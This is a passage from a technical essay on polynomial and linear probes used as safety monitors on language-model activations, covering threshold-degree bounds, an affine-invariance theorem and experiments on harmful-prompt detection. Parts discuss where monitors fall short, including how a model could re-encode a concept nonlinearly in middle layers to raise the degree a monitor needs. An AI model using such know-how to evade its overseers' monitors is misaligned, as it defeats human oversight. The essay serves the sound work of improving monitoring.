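| more than 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 14 |
| 0.001 | 20 |
| none | no degree |

The first two rows are easy to check. When both scores are high, their sum is at least 2η, and otherwise it is at most 1 − η. If η is more than 1/3, a cutoff between these two values separates the cases, so a single linear probe is enough. At η = 0.2 no such cutoff exists, but the quadratic (s₁ + 0.5)(s₂ + 0.5) still separates the cases. It is at least 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 when both scores are high and at most 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 otherwise.

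The next three rows come from a general two-step construction. In 1964 Donald Newman showed how to approximate the sign of a number by a ratio of two polynomials, r(s), which is near +1 for positive *s* and near −1 for negative *s*. If the error is below ½ for each score, r(s₁) + r(s₂) − 1 is positive exactly when both scores are. Richard Beigel, Nick Reingold and Daniel Spielman saw that multiplying this expression by the denominators, which are positive, gives a polynomial with the same sign. Newman's ratio reaches the required error once its degree exceeds log₂(1/η), and the final polynomial has at most twice that degree. A better polynomial might have a somewhat lower degree, but not much lower when the margin is small, because Bun and Juvekar show that the degree must grow at least in proportion to log(1/η).

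The same ratio between the largest and smallest scores explains the known results on bits. If a linear test has whole-number weights, its smallest possible score is around 1 and its largest is at most about the sum of the weights, *N*, so a degree of order log *N* is enough for the AND of two such tests. For two majority votes on *n* bits each, this is log *n*, and *The intersection of two halfspaces has high threshold degree* proved that no lower order is enough. If the weights double from one group of bits to the next, *N* can be exponentially large. The same paper used such weights to build two tests on *n* bits whose AND has a threshold degree of order √n. *Optimal bounds for sign-representing the intersection of two halfspaces by polynomials* (Sherstov, 2009) raised this to a constant fraction of *n*, which is the highest possible order. That proof picked the weights at random, and *The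 Hardest Halfspace* (Sherstov, 2019) later gave an explicit way to construct them.

These lower bounds were hard to prove because a polynomial can use the individual bits, not just their weighted sum. For some weights, this cuts the degree needed to approximate a linear test from *n* to 1. Averaging over rearrangements of the bits can't rule this out, since swapping two bits with different weights changes the sum. The first of the three papers avoided this problem by using dual polynomials. It proved that any polynomial for an AND of two functions on separate inputs yields ratios that approximate each function, with at most four times the degree. The degree of the construction with ratios is therefore always within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

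These limits may matter little for a monitor that can tolerate some errors. Suppose the two scores are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, with no margin. No polynomial is right on every input, yet a linear probe that adds the scores has an AUROC of 35/36, or about 0.97. The problem would be serious only if the scores varied over many orders of magnitude, so that a small negative score often came with a large positive one.

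Linear rules keep some accuracy even on the worst mix of inputs. Suppose one monitor runs only the first test, another runs only the second, and a third never flags anything. At least two of the three are right on every input. If both scores are high, both tests are right. If only one is high, the test with the low score and the monitor that never flags are right. So on any mix of inputs, at least one of the three monitors is right at least two thirds of the time. Bun and Juvekar use this argument to show how far apart exact and approximate rules can be. Two thirds is a weak guarantee for a monitor, since the best of the three may be the one that never flags.

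### Joining probes by AND and OR

The simplest way to compute "both scores are high" is to run both probes and flag the input when both fire. For Mistral-7B this takes 8,194 coefficients, compared with 8.4 million for a full quadratic, and it is exact at any margin. Ten linear probes, one for each box, joined by AND compute the box rule of degree 10. Joining probes by OR works the same way, and a single polynomial faces the same limits with OR as with AND, since "either score is high" is the opposite of "both scores are low".

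Threshold degree does not limit a monitor that applies a cutoff to each score before combining them, as the network that counts ones to compute parity does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes an intersection of halfspaces as a two-layer network, with linear tests in the first layer and an AND gate in the second. Such a monitor needs almost no extra compute to run.

A pair of linear probes has an advantage because its two directions can be chosen to suit the concept. A polynomial monitor starts from a fixed list of features, the products of activation entries, and learns only how to weight them. Bun and Juvekar proved that any fixed list of features, polynomial or not, must grow exponentially with *d* if it is to work for every AND of two linear tests in *d* dimensions, using one weighted sum and one cutoff. Two adjustable probes need only 2*d* + 2 coefficients. (OpenAI's GPT-6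 Astra found the first proofs behind the paper, which Bun and Juvekar then simplified and strengthened.)

The builder still has to find the directions. This is easy with labels for each part, such as "the request is about malware" and "the answer contains working code", because each part is then an ordinary linear probe. But if training had re-encoded a concept as an AND of linear tests along two unfamiliar directions, the builder would have labels only for the whole concept. Learning the two tests, or halfspaces, from such labels is notoriously hard when nothing is assumed about how the inputs are distributed. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) made the first large advance on this problem, with an algorithm that takes about 2 to the power √d steps in d dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. For 4,096 dimensions, that is still more than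 10¹⁹ steps.

Those figures are for the worst case, and the task is easier on some kinds of data. When the inputs are uniformly random bits, low-degree polynomials can approximate an AND of a fixed number of linear tests to any chosen accuracy, because few inputs fall close to a cutoff. A margin also helps. *Learning Intersections of Two Margin Halfspaces under Factorizable Distributions* (2025) shows that a degree-2 polynomial matches the AND exactly within a thin enough slice of the input space in a suitable direction. Within the slice, both tests depend on the same number, so they set at most a lower and an upper limit on it, and a quadratic can change sign at both limits.

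## The symmetry theorem: rotating or shifting activations does not change the degree

The last two sections measured degree in bits or scores chosen in advance. Activations have no such natural coordinates. Two training runs can store the same information along different directions, and if a rotation could turn a linear concept into a quadratic one, we would learn little about a model from its readout degree. Lee and Kondor proved that no rotation or shift can do this. They also argued that the result makes polynomials the natural family of probes, and that the degree a concept needs is a property of the task, not the network. The theorem holds, but their experiments only partly support the last claim.

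### Changing coordinates

An affine map multiplies an activation *h* by a matrix *A* and adds a fixed vector *b*, which gives h′ = Ah + b. If *A* has an inverse, we can recover *h* from h′. Rotations, shifts and stretches are all affine maps.

Suppose a polynomial *p* of degree *d* detects a concept in *h*. Substituting h = A⁻¹(h′ − b) gives a polynomial in h′ with the same value on every input. Each entry of *h* is a weighted sum of the entries of h′ plus a constant, so a product of *d* entries of *h* becomes a product of *d* such sums, and its degree is still at most *d*. The reverse substitution shows that the degree can't fall either. The readout degree is therefore the same in both coordinate systems, at any required accuracy. (Minsky and Papert's group invariance theorem also relies on symmetry, but it averages over changes that leave the function itself unchanged.)

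A rotation can change a polynomial's individual terms while leaving its degree the same. For example, a rotation by 45 degrees turns h₁h₂ into (u² − v²)/2, which has no product of different entries. A probe that may use only certain products can therefore fail after a rotation. Lee and Kondor tested this on a quadratic target in 64 dimensions, with 20 random affine maps in each of five runs. When they rewrote the coefficients of a full quadratic for the new coordinates, its scores matched the old ones to about 11 decimal places. A probe restricted to the same 50 products throughout did far worse than always guessing the average.

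An affine map can defeat fixed probes, and it can also cause problems for retrained ones. A retrained probe of the same degree can succeed in principle, but if the map shrinks the concept's direction a thousandfold, the probe's coefficients have to be a thousand times larger. Standard fitting methods penalise large coefficients, and any noise that enters after the shrinking is larger relative to the concept's signal.

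### Models with identical outputs

Affine maps matter here because they are the only changes at a language model's final layer that leave its outputs unchanged. The output layer has a readout vector for each token in the vocabulary. It multiplies the final activation by that vector to get the token's score, sometimes adding a constant called a bias. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If we rotate every activation and rotate the readout vectors to match, the scores stay the same.

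The theorem is the converse. Take two models with final activations h(x) and h′(x) of the same length *n*, and suppose that they give every token the same probability on every input *x*. Leaving biases aside, the proof goes as follows:

1. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. So for any two tokens, the difference between their scores is the same in both models.
2. Subtract the first token's readout vector from all the others. Choose *n* of the resulting vectors that are linearly independent and stack them as the rows of a matrix *L*. Let L′ be the matrix for the same tokens in the second model. Then L h(x) = L′ h′(x) for every input.
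3. L′ has an inverse. If some weighted sum of its rows were zero, the same weighted sum of the rows of *L* would give zero when multiplied by every activation h(x). Since the activations span the whole space, that sum would have to be zero too, but the rows of *L* are independent.
4. Therefore h′(x) = L′⁻¹L h(x), with the same matrix for every input.

If the output layer has biases, the same steps give a matrix and a shift, provided the activations do not all lie on one flat surface. Earlier papers proved the version without a shift. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates that result and then tests its robustness. The proof assumes that the differences between readout vectors span the space. Nielsen and colleagues consider this easy to satisfy in a model like GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000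 tokens and activations with on the order of a thousand entries.

If the assumption fails, the output layer ignores some directions of the activation, and two models with identical outputs can differ in any way along those directions. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proved that identical outputs then fix only the part of the activation that affects the scores, again up to an invertible linear map. Under suitable conditions, a linear property, such as a direction that shows whether a text is in English, holds either in all models with the same outputs or in none. A concept stored in the ignored directions could have any degree. But only the output layer follows the final layer, so a concept stored only in those directions could not influence the next token.

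The assumption of exactly equal outputs is more fragile. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have almost identical output probabilities even when no linear map takes one model's activations, even approximately, to the other's. Their construction can raise the readout degree. Suppose, for example, that a model has four tokens, A, B, C and D, with readout vectors that point north, east, south and west, and that each activation lies close to the readout vector of the most likely token. A straight line then separates the inputs where the next token is A or B from the rest. In a second model, the readout vectors and activations for B and C are swapped. A and B are now opposite each other, as in XOR, and the same concept needs degree 2. If the readout vectors are long enough, both models give the most likely token a probability of nearly 1, so their outputs are almost the same.

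Lee and Kondor also proved that if two models' scores nearly agree, then a linear map nearly takes one set of activations to the other. This is consistent with the previous result because their theorem concerns scores, while the previous result concerns probabilities. When a model is almost certain of the next token, large changes in the other tokens' scores hardly affect the probabilities.

The example with four tokens also depends on having only two dimensions. In three dimensions, a plane can separate any group of four clusters in general position from the rest. Language models have thousands of dimensions, but also tens of thousands of tokens, so they may still have to crowd some tokens together. Nielsen and colleagues found substantially different representations in image classifiers that performed similarly well, apparently through a similar mechanism, but they did not measure whether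 any concept's degree had changed.

### Why polynomials

Substitution shows that the polynomials of degree up to *d* are a stable family, meaning that an affine change of coordinates turns each member into another member. Lee and Kondor also proved a converse for any family that consists of all weighted sums of a finite list of continuous functions of the activation. If such a family is stable under every invertible affine map, it contains either only the zero function or exactly the polynomials up to some degree.

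The proof uses one kind of affine map after another:

1. **Shifts.** If *f* is in the family, so is the difference between *f* and a slightly shifted copy of *f*, divided by the size of the shift. As the shift shrinks, this approaches the derivative of *f*. A family built from a finite list contains its own limits, so it contains the derivative. (If *f* might not be smooth, averaging shifted copies of it settles the matter.)
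2. **Finiteness.** Since the family is finite-dimensional, repeated differentiation must eventually give a combination of earlier derivatives. The only functions that behave this way are sums of polynomials multiplied by exponentials, where sines and cosines count as exponentials with complex exponents.
3. **Stretches.** Stretching turns eˣ into e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on. No finite list can produce all of these, so the exponentials drop out and only polynomials remain.
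4. **Mixing coordinates.** Stretching by several different amounts separates a polynomial into its parts of each degree. One term of the highest degree then produces all the others. For example, replacing x₁ by x₁ + x₂ turns x₁² into x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², which brings in the product x₁x₂.
5. **Derivatives again.** Differentiating the terms of the highest degree gives all the terms of lower degree.

Parts of this result are much older. Charles Loewner proved in 1959 that, in two or more dimensions, a family of functions that is stable under rotations, reflections and shifts can contain only polynomials. *On Loewner's characterization of polynomials* (Almira, 2016) gave a short new proof and noted that the result fails in one dimension, where the sums of 2ˣ and 2⁻ˣ form a stable family. *Characterization of polynomials by their invariance properties* (Almira and Hu, 2025) extended the theorem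 to other groups of matrices.

If only rotations and shifts are allowed, though, a stable family need not contain every polynomial up to its highest degree. For example, combining a constant, the *n* entries of the activation and its squared length gives a family with only *n* + 2 dimensions. Its probes can flag activations within a given distance of some centre. Rotations and shifts preserve this family, but stretching one axis turns a sphere into an ellipsoid, which the family cannot describe. The requirement to include every product of two entries therefore comes from allowing all invertible matrices.

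The theorem covers only families in which the sum of two probes is another probe of the same kind, so it does not show that monitors ought to be polynomials. Neural networks with ten hidden units are just as stable under affine maps, because their first layer can absorb the change of coordinates. Pairs of linear probes joined by AND are too. But neither family is closed under addition. For example, adding two networks of ten units generally takes twenty. The theorem does establish that degree is a measure of complexity that does not depend on coordinates, which is all the readout degree requires.

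### Points on a circle

In Lee and Kondor's XOR experiment, the quadratic probe was still perfect after they applied further affine maps to the activations. To test higher degrees, they spaced 2*N* points evenly around a circle and gave them alternating positive and negative labels. For each *N* from 2 to 8, a probe of degree *N* − 1 stayed at chance, while a probe of degree *N* scored between 0.985 and 0.995 on held-out points.

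Counting sign changes proves that degree *N* is necessary. On a circle, a polynomial of degree *d* is a sum of sines and cosines of the angle θ with frequencies up to *d*, so it crosses zero at most 2*d* times. Alternating labels require 2*N* crossings, so *d* must be at least *N*. Degree *N* is enough because cos(*N*θ) is a polynomial of degree *N* in the two coordinates. For *N* = 2, this polynomial is x² − y², which is XOR after a rotation.

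The probes that Lee and Kondor trained scored at chance, but the best possible probes do better. Mislabeling one positive point removes two of the required crossings, so a polynomial of degree *d* can label all but *N* − *d* of the 2*N* points correctly, for a best accuracy of 1/2 + *d*/(2*N*). With 16 points, a polynomial of degree 7 can label 15 correctly. Logistic regression does not find that polynomial because every polynomial of degree below *N* has the same total over the positive points as over the negative ones. The logistic loss is therefore lowest when all the weights are zero, as it was on XOR.

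High degree also makes the circle more sensitive to noise, because the points get closer together as their number grows. On a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 1.41 apart at *N* = 2 and 0.39 apart at *N* = 8. The last column below gives the share of inputs that end up closer to a point with the wrong label when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 is added to each coordinate.

| Degree needed (*N*) | Distance between neighbours | Best accuracy of a linear rule | Best accuracy at degree *N* − 1 | Labels lost to noise |
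|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 75% | 75% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 67% | 83% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 0.77 | 63% | 88% | 5.6% |
| 8 | 0.39 | 56% | 94% | 32% |

No decoder of any degree can recover the lost labels from these two coordinates, so the noise hurts the model as much as the monitor. The 16-point circle would have to be 3.6 times as large to match the spacing of the four-point circle, and unusually large activations along two directions might be easy to spot.

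Spreading the concept over more directions makes it less sensitive to noise. The parity of eight bits also needs degree 8. If it uses eight directions and the activations still have length 1, the nearest points with different labels are 0.71 apart, compared with 0.39 on the circle. Noise of 0.1 in each coordinate flips about 0.2% of the parity labels, compared with about 5% of the labels on the circle. A model with thousands of dimensions would not need to squeeze a high-degree concept into two, but it would have to write each extra bit accurately.

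### Does the degree belong to the task?

The circle and XOR data are both artificial, so Lee and Kondor looked for the same pattern in language models. They ran their experiment with statements about A, B and C on six layers each of two small open models, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m.

Besides "A and B", XOR and parity, the experiments included "A and B and C" and "at least two of the three", which both needed degree 1. The degree needed matched theory for all five tasks at every layer. On parity, linear rules had an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.48, quadratic rules reached at most 0.68, and cubic rules reached at least 0.999.

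Most of this result follows from the design. The three linear probes had a perfect AUROC of 1.000 at every layer, so the polynomials received three almost clean bits. Minsky and Papert proved that parity on three clean bits needs degree 3, so the degree would be 3 whichever network supplied the bits. The experiment's finding about Pythia is that the three statements stay linearly readable at every layer. If Pythia also had a separate direction for the parity itself, the polynomials would have missed it, as with XOR.

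The experiment on subject-verb agreement has the same limitation, although it uses real text. Lee and Kondor trained 30 linear probes for grammatical features such as number and tense and applied them to a subject and a verb, which gave 60 scores. The task was to decide whether the two words agree in number, which is the opposite of XOR because they agree if both are singular or both are plural. Lee and Kondor fitted a linear rule, a full quadratic, and a rank-1 quadratic, which multiplies two weighted sums of the scores and adds a linear part.

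| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The AUROCs clearly support a product of two features. The linear rule still does much better than the 0.5 it would get on balanced XOR, perhaps because singular words are more common than plural ones. If 64% of the subjects and 64% of the verbs were singular, adding up how singular each word looks would give an AUROC of 0.76, because most agreeing pairs would be singular.

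However, each subject and verb came from different sentences. Lee and Kondor did this so that a probe could not succeed by recognising the sentence, but it also means that the model never saw the two words together. Neither activation could contain the answer, so the probe had to compute it. In a real sentence, the model has already read the subject by the time it reaches a verb that follows it, and the verb's activation might show directly whether the two agree. A linear probe could then be enough. (Lee and Kondor's example from safety monitoring, which compares the risk of a request with whether the model refused it, also combines the scores of separate probes.)

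Concepts that describe a single word gained less from a higher degree. For "a singular noun that is the subject" in Pythia-410m, the AUROC rose from 0.973 with a linear rule to 0.987 with a quadratic rule, and a cubic rule did not raise it further.

The way a network stores a concept can also determine its degree. *One axis and two features*, a post about an AI safety puzzle from the course provider BlueDot, describes a small text classifier that stores two independent features along the same direction. One feature determines the sign of the activation along that direction, and the other determines its size. If *s* is the position along the direction, a linear probe can read the first feature from the sign of *s*. The second requires a rule such as s² > c, which has degree 2. Both features are yes-or-no properties, and the second requires a quadratic only because of how the network stores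 it. Because the classifier came from a puzzle, it is evidence that such storage is possible, but not that it is common.

Lee and Kondor's claim therefore holds once the basic concepts are fixed and linearly readable. But training determines, and could change, which concepts are linearly readable. None of the models in these experiments had been under pressure from a monitor, so we can't tell from the results how far such pressure would change the degree.

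### What a re-encoding would have to do

Affine maps do not change the degree, so only a nonlinear re-encoding can raise it. How far it can rise depends on how hard it is to recover the old activations from the new ones. Suppose each entry of the old activation is a polynomial of degree at most *m* in the entries of the new one. If a polynomial of degree *d* detected the concept before, substituting these polynomials into it gives one of degree at most *md* that detects the concept equally well afterwards. The readout degree can therefore grow at most *m*-fold. For example, if a model replaced one bit with two new bits whose XOR equals the old one, *m* would be 2, and a linear concept would need at most a quadratic monitor.

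The degree can also grow less. If the old bit is the AND of two new bits, it equals their product, so *m* is again 2. But AND has threshold degree 1, so a linear probe still works.

This bound concerns the map from the new activations back to the old ones, which can have a much higher degree than the encoding itself. Suppose a model leaves h₁ unchanged and adds to each later entry the square of the original entry before it, so that h₂′ = h₂ + h₁², h₃′ = h₃ + h₂², and so on. This encoding has degree 2. Recovering h₂ as h₂′ − h₁′² also takes degree 2, but recovering h₃ as h₃′ − (h₂′ − h₁′²)² takes degree 4. The degree doubles with each further entry and reaches 512 at the tenth.

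If the entries can take any real values, no polynomial of lower degree has the same sign as h₁₀ everywhere. A monitor that tolerates errors would need a much lower degree, especially if the entries are small, because the squares are then only slight corrections. The model must also decode the concept to use it. Undoing the squares one at a time takes nine sequential steps, and the model has a limited number of layers left for them.

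The theorem applies exactly at the final layer because no layers follow it. Under the spanning assumptions above, training that leaves every output probability unchanged cannot raise any concept's readout degree there. But monitors usually read earlier layers. Lee and Kondor's own safety probes used activations from 75% of the way through the model. The layers after that point are nonlinear, so they can undo many changes besides affine ones. A model could in principle re-encode a concept in a middle layer, decode it later and produce the same outputs as before. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that the symmetry need not be exactly affine in middle layers.

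Their transfer experiments suggest that it is often roughly linear in practice. They trained linear probes on Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-7B and used unlabeled texts to fit a linear map between its activations and those of Mistral-7B, which a different company had trained separately. The transferred probes had an AUROC on Mistral-7B of between 0.67, for jailbreak attempts, and 0.97, for positive or negative sentiment. On an untrained network with random weights, four of the five probes were close to chance. Several concepts were therefore linearly readable in both trained models, but neither model had been trained to avoid the probes, so this is evidence about ordinary training.

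## Polynomial monitors for harmful prompts: what higher degree buys and costs

The most common use of a deployed monitor is to flag harmful requests, and linear probes already do this fairly well. A monitor of higher degree might catch some of what they miss. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, fitted monitors of up to degree 5 to four open language models and compared them with linear probes on the same activations. The higher-degree monitors did slightly better, but much of their advantage disappeared when the linear probe used activations from a better layer.

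### A polynomial built from powers

A full polynomial of degree 5 is out of the question at the size of current activations, so Oldfield and colleagues built each degree from powers of a few weighted sums. Let *z* be the activation averaged over all tokens in the prompt. The monitor's score is

w₀ + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ, with *k* from 2 to 5 and *r* from 1 to 64.

The first two parts are an ordinary linear probe. For each higher degree *k*, the monitor computes 64 weighted sums of the entries, raises each to the power *k*, and adds the results with weights λ. The number of weighted sums is the term's rank. Oldfield and colleagues call the whole monitor a truncated polynomial classifier because an operator can stop after any degree and still have a usable score.

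With bits coded as +1 and −1, one square is enough for XOR: (x₁ − x₂)² is 4 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Longer products need more powers. For example, 24x₁x₂x₃ equals

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)³ + (x₁ − x₂ − x₃)³ + (x₂ − x₁ − x₃)³ + (x₃ − x₁ − x₂)³.

A product of *k* different bits requires 2ᵏ⁻¹ powers, or 16 at degree 5, so a rank of 64 is more than enough to represent the parity of five bits.

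The researchers train the polynomial one degree at a time. They fit a linear probe and freeze it, then fit the quadratic term to improve the combined score, freeze that, and move on to the cubic. When they trained all the terms together instead, the full polynomial worked but the shortened versions were unreliable. The step-by-step method can miss some concepts, though. If a concept were the parity of three random bits, neither the linear probe nor the quadratic term would do better than guessing, and a builder who stopped when extra terms stopped helping would never reach the cubic that works.

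The same structure lets the monitor run as a cascade. It turns the linear score into a probability and stops if the answer is clear, for example below 10% or above 90%. Otherwise it adds the quadratic term and checks again, and so on up to degree 5. A rank-64 term takes 64 times as much computation as the linear probe, so sending one prompt in 64 to the quadratic stage doubles the average computation per prompt. Oldfield and colleagues found that the cascade often performed as well as the full polynomial with slightly more computation than the linear probe alone.

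That saving is small relative to the model's own computation. All five degrees together take about 1.4 million multiplications per prompt, while a 27-billion-parameter model does roughly 27 billion for every token. The cascade also relies heavily on its first stage, because a harmful prompt that the linear probe confidently passes never reaches the higher terms.

Averaging over tokens before taking powers is another limitation. The order matters for products, though not for a linear probe. Suppose two bits vary randomly from token to token while their XOR stays the same. Each bit averages to about zero over a long prompt, so a polynomial in the average gets almost no information about the XOR. A quadratic applied at each token before averaging would still detect it.

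### What degree 5 gained

The four models were Google's Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen3 (30 billion), OpenAI's gpt-oss (20 billion) and Meta's Llama 3.2 (3 billion). The main dataset, WildGuardMix, has about 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, each labelled harmful or harmless. Many are adversarial. Oldfield and colleagues also used BeaverTails, which has 301,000 training and 30,000 test examples. Its labels apply to a question and answer together, so they are only a rough guide to whether the question itself is harmful.

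The table gives F1 scores on the WildGuardMix test set. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts the monitor flags. A perfect score is 100. The bilinear probe is a simpler monitor of degree 2. The neural network has about as many parameters as the degree-5 polynomial.

| Model | Linear | Bilinear (degree 2) | Neural network | Degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
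| Gemma 3 | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The degree-5 monitor beat the linear probe on every model, by 0.04 to 1.35 percentage points of accuracy. One point is 17 prompts on this test set, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. On Gemma, degree 2 already gave most of the gain, and on Llama the bilinear probe beat degree 5. Adding terms did not always raise scores. When the researchers continued to degree 10 on Gemma, scores levelled off.

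The choice of layer mattered about as much as the degree. The Llama scores in the table come from layer 16. In a separate sweep over layers, the linear probe at layer 12 scored 84.62, which is higher than degree 5 at layer 16 and only 0.16 points below degree 5 at layer 12. Layer 12 also had the best validation scores, so a builder could have picked it without looking at the test set. The pattern was similar in Gemma, where degree 5 scored 88.50 and the linear probe 86.86 at layer 40, but the gap was half as large at layer 32. If the required accuracy is an F1 of 88, harmfulness has a readout degree of 1 at layer 32 of Gemma, but the linear probe falls short at layer 40.

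Changing the data affected the scores much more than raising the degree did. On validation prompts held out from the training set, the linear probes averaged 96.5 across the four models and the degree-5 monitors averaged 97.8. On the separate test set, those averages fell to 85.9 and 86.7, so raising the degree recovered only about one point of the linear probes' drop of about eleven.

The paper's headline result is that polynomial monitors were up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a linear probe on some categories of harm. That result comes from Gemma at layer 40, where the linear probe was weaker, and from the two categories that improved most: private information about individuals, and social stereotypes and discrimination. Each category includes only some of the 1,700 test prompts, so a gain of that size may be based on few examples.

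The best evidence for using a higher degree comes from ToxicChat, a dataset the monitors were not trained on. It has 5,083 prompts, about 7% of them toxic. The linear probe from layer 40 of Gemma caught 78.7% of the toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 12.5% of the others. The degree-5 monitor caught 82.2% and wrongly flagged 8.0%. Since both kinds of error fell, a different cutoff can't explain the whole improvement. F1 rose from 46.3 to 57.7. A neural network of the same size reached 53.0, so nonlinear monitors in general seem able to achieve part of this gain.

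### The price in coefficients and labels

The main drawback of a higher degree is that the monitor is harder to fit. The table below shows the calculation for activations of length 5,120, as in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-14B. The last column divides by the roughly 69,400 WildGuardMix prompts left for training after a fifth are set aside for validation.

| Monitor | Coefficients | Coefficients per training prompt |
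|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5,121 | 0.07 |
| One rank-64 term | 327,744 | 5 |
| Degree 5, rank 64 | 1.3 million | 19 |
| Full quadratic | 13.1 million | 189 |
| Full cubic | 22.4 billion | 320,000 |
| Full degree 5 | 29 quadrillion | 420 billion |

A rank-64 term has the same number of parameters at every degree because only the exponent changes, whereas the number of parameters in a full polynomial grows by a factor of more than a thousand with each added degree.

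If a monitor has at least as many independent features as training examples, it can fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so high accuracy on the training data is no evidence that it will work on new data. This is overfitting, and a full quadratic on these activations would be very prone to it because it would have far more features than training examples. Even in Lee and Kondor's experiment on subject-verb agreement, with only 1,830 features and 4,000 training pairs, the full quadratic's AUROC was 0.13 to 0.18 lower on new data than on the training data. For the rank-1 quadratic, the difference was at most 0.03.

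Even the rank-64 monitor has many more coefficients than WildGuardMix has prompts. Oldfield and colleagues limited overfitting by penalising large weights, randomly switching off parts of the monitor during training, and choosing the settings on validation prompts. They did not test small datasets, but expect them to need stronger measures. With the 1,000 labels Duan had for a monitor, a single rank-64 term would have over 300 coefficients per label.

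With rank 1, the polynomial monitors often failed to improve on linear probes, whereas ranks from 32 to 256 all gave similar results. Lee and Kondor did well with rank 1, but their target was a single product of two features. Their definition of rank also allows more per term, because each term multiplies two different weighted sums, which would take two squares in the polynomial monitors' form.

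### Few directions or few products

A builder could also shrink a polynomial by leaving out all the weighted sums and using only a short list of products, such as h₃h₇ and h₁₂h₄₀. Such a probe has far fewer coefficients, but it can fail after an affine change of coordinates, as it did in Lee and Kondor's test with 50 products.

Low rank avoids this because a weighted sum of the old entries is still one weighted sum of the new ones. If h = Ah′, then u·h equals (Aᵀu)·h′, where Aᵀ is *A* with its rows and columns swapped, so a sum of 64 powers is still a sum of 64 powers. Shifts are slightly messier because replacing u·h by v·h′ + c and expanding the power brings in lower powers of v·h′, which may push a lower-degree term over its limit of 64. Lee and Kondor handle this by adding a constant inside each factor and allowing every polynomial of lower degree. Subtracting the average activation before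 fitting would also remove the problem.

An experiment confirmed that low-rank probes still work after affine changes to the data. The task was to predict the area of a rectangle from 64 numbers that mixed its width and height with noise. A low-rank probe explained 99.1% of the variation in area, both before and after it was moved between four versions of the data related by affine maps.

Some differences between the families remain after refitting. On 29 coordinates derived from the activations of Pythia-70m, Lee and Kondor refitted several kinds of probe after each of 20 random affine changes. The rank-1 and full quadratics had the same average AUROC, 0.985, but the full quadratic's score varied almost four times as much. A small neural network averaged 0.848, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The results of standard fitting methods depend on the scale and direction of the coordinates,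 and changing these affected the more flexible probes more.

Coordinates also matter for one advertised benefit of polynomial monitors. Oldfield and colleagues point out that a quadratic term lets a developer calculate how much each pair of activation entries contributed to a decision. Gemma's monitor gave a request for nuclear bomb instructions a score of 18.11 at degree 2, and each of the most influential pairs added only about 0.005. The calculation is exact, but it spreads the explanation over more than 14 million pairs, and rotating the activations would change the pairs without changing the score.

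### Concepts that gain from degree and concepts that don't

Whether the extra coefficients are worth it depends on the concept. Lee and Kondor fitted probes for grammatical number, singular or plural, to the raw activations of Pythia-70m. A linear probe with 513 coefficients reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919 after 38 seconds of training. A full quadratic probe with 131,841 coefficients took 44 minutes and reached 0.917. On the next larger Pythia model, the full quadratic did not finish within their computing budget, while the linear probe scored 0.926. Grammatical number is already linear in these activations, so a higher degree adds computation without improving accuracy.

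The other extreme is a concept that compares two others. A safety team may want to know when a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Such a mistake is an XOR, because exactly one of "the prompt is harmful" and "the model refused" is true. Lee and Kondor generated 2,000 responses from Qwen-2.5-7B using 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, each under a strict and a permissive set of instructions. They trained a linear probe for risk and another for refusal, which had AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992, then combined the two scores to detect mistakes. A linear combination had an AUROC of 0.906, a rank-1 quadratic 0.976 and a full quadratic 0.974.

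The linear combination would have scored 0.5 on a balanced XOR, so the four cases were probably far from equally common. For example, if the model rarely refuses harmless prompts, nearly every mistake is a harmful request that it answers, and a degree-1 monitor can detect "harmful and not refused". The quadratic takes very little compute because it has only two numbers as input. The result supports combining good linear probes, but it doesn't show what degree the mistake has in the raw activations, where the model might represent it directly.

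Products are much harder to find without such probes. In the agreement experiment on Pythia-410m, Lee and Kondor also tried raw activations, multiplying each entry for the subject by the matching entry for the verb. This raised the AUROC from 0.636 for a linear probe to 0.723, well short of the 0.955 that a rank-1 quadratic reached on the probe scores. Part of the shortfall may come from the choice of products, since the model need not encode grammatical number in matching entries for the two words.

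For some concepts, neither linear nor nonlinear probes work. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared linear probes with two-layer neural networks on 17 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. On a group of concepts that includes causation, contrast and hedging, both were close to chance, and the networks' AUROC was 0.008 to 0.18 lower than the linear probes' because the networks overfitted. Agarwal concludes that the representation is the limiting factor, and that these concepts have no nonlinear structure a probe could exploit.

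Averaging may be a simpler explanation for part of this. The probes read an average over 300 to 500 tokens, and the negative examples were the same passages with the telltale words removed or replaced. Only a few tokens differed, so the averages barely changed. But a reference method that weighted tokens by their influence also stayed near chance, so averaging may not explain everything. Also, 1,400 training examples per concept is few for a nonlinear probe, so its failure can't rule out a concept of high degree.

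For toxicity, by contrast, the neural network beat the linear probe on all three models by at least 0.03, the margin Agarwal had set in advance for calling a concept nonlinear. Together with the ToxicChat result, this suggests that linear probes miss part of some safety concepts. In the cases measured so far, that part is small compared with what they detect.

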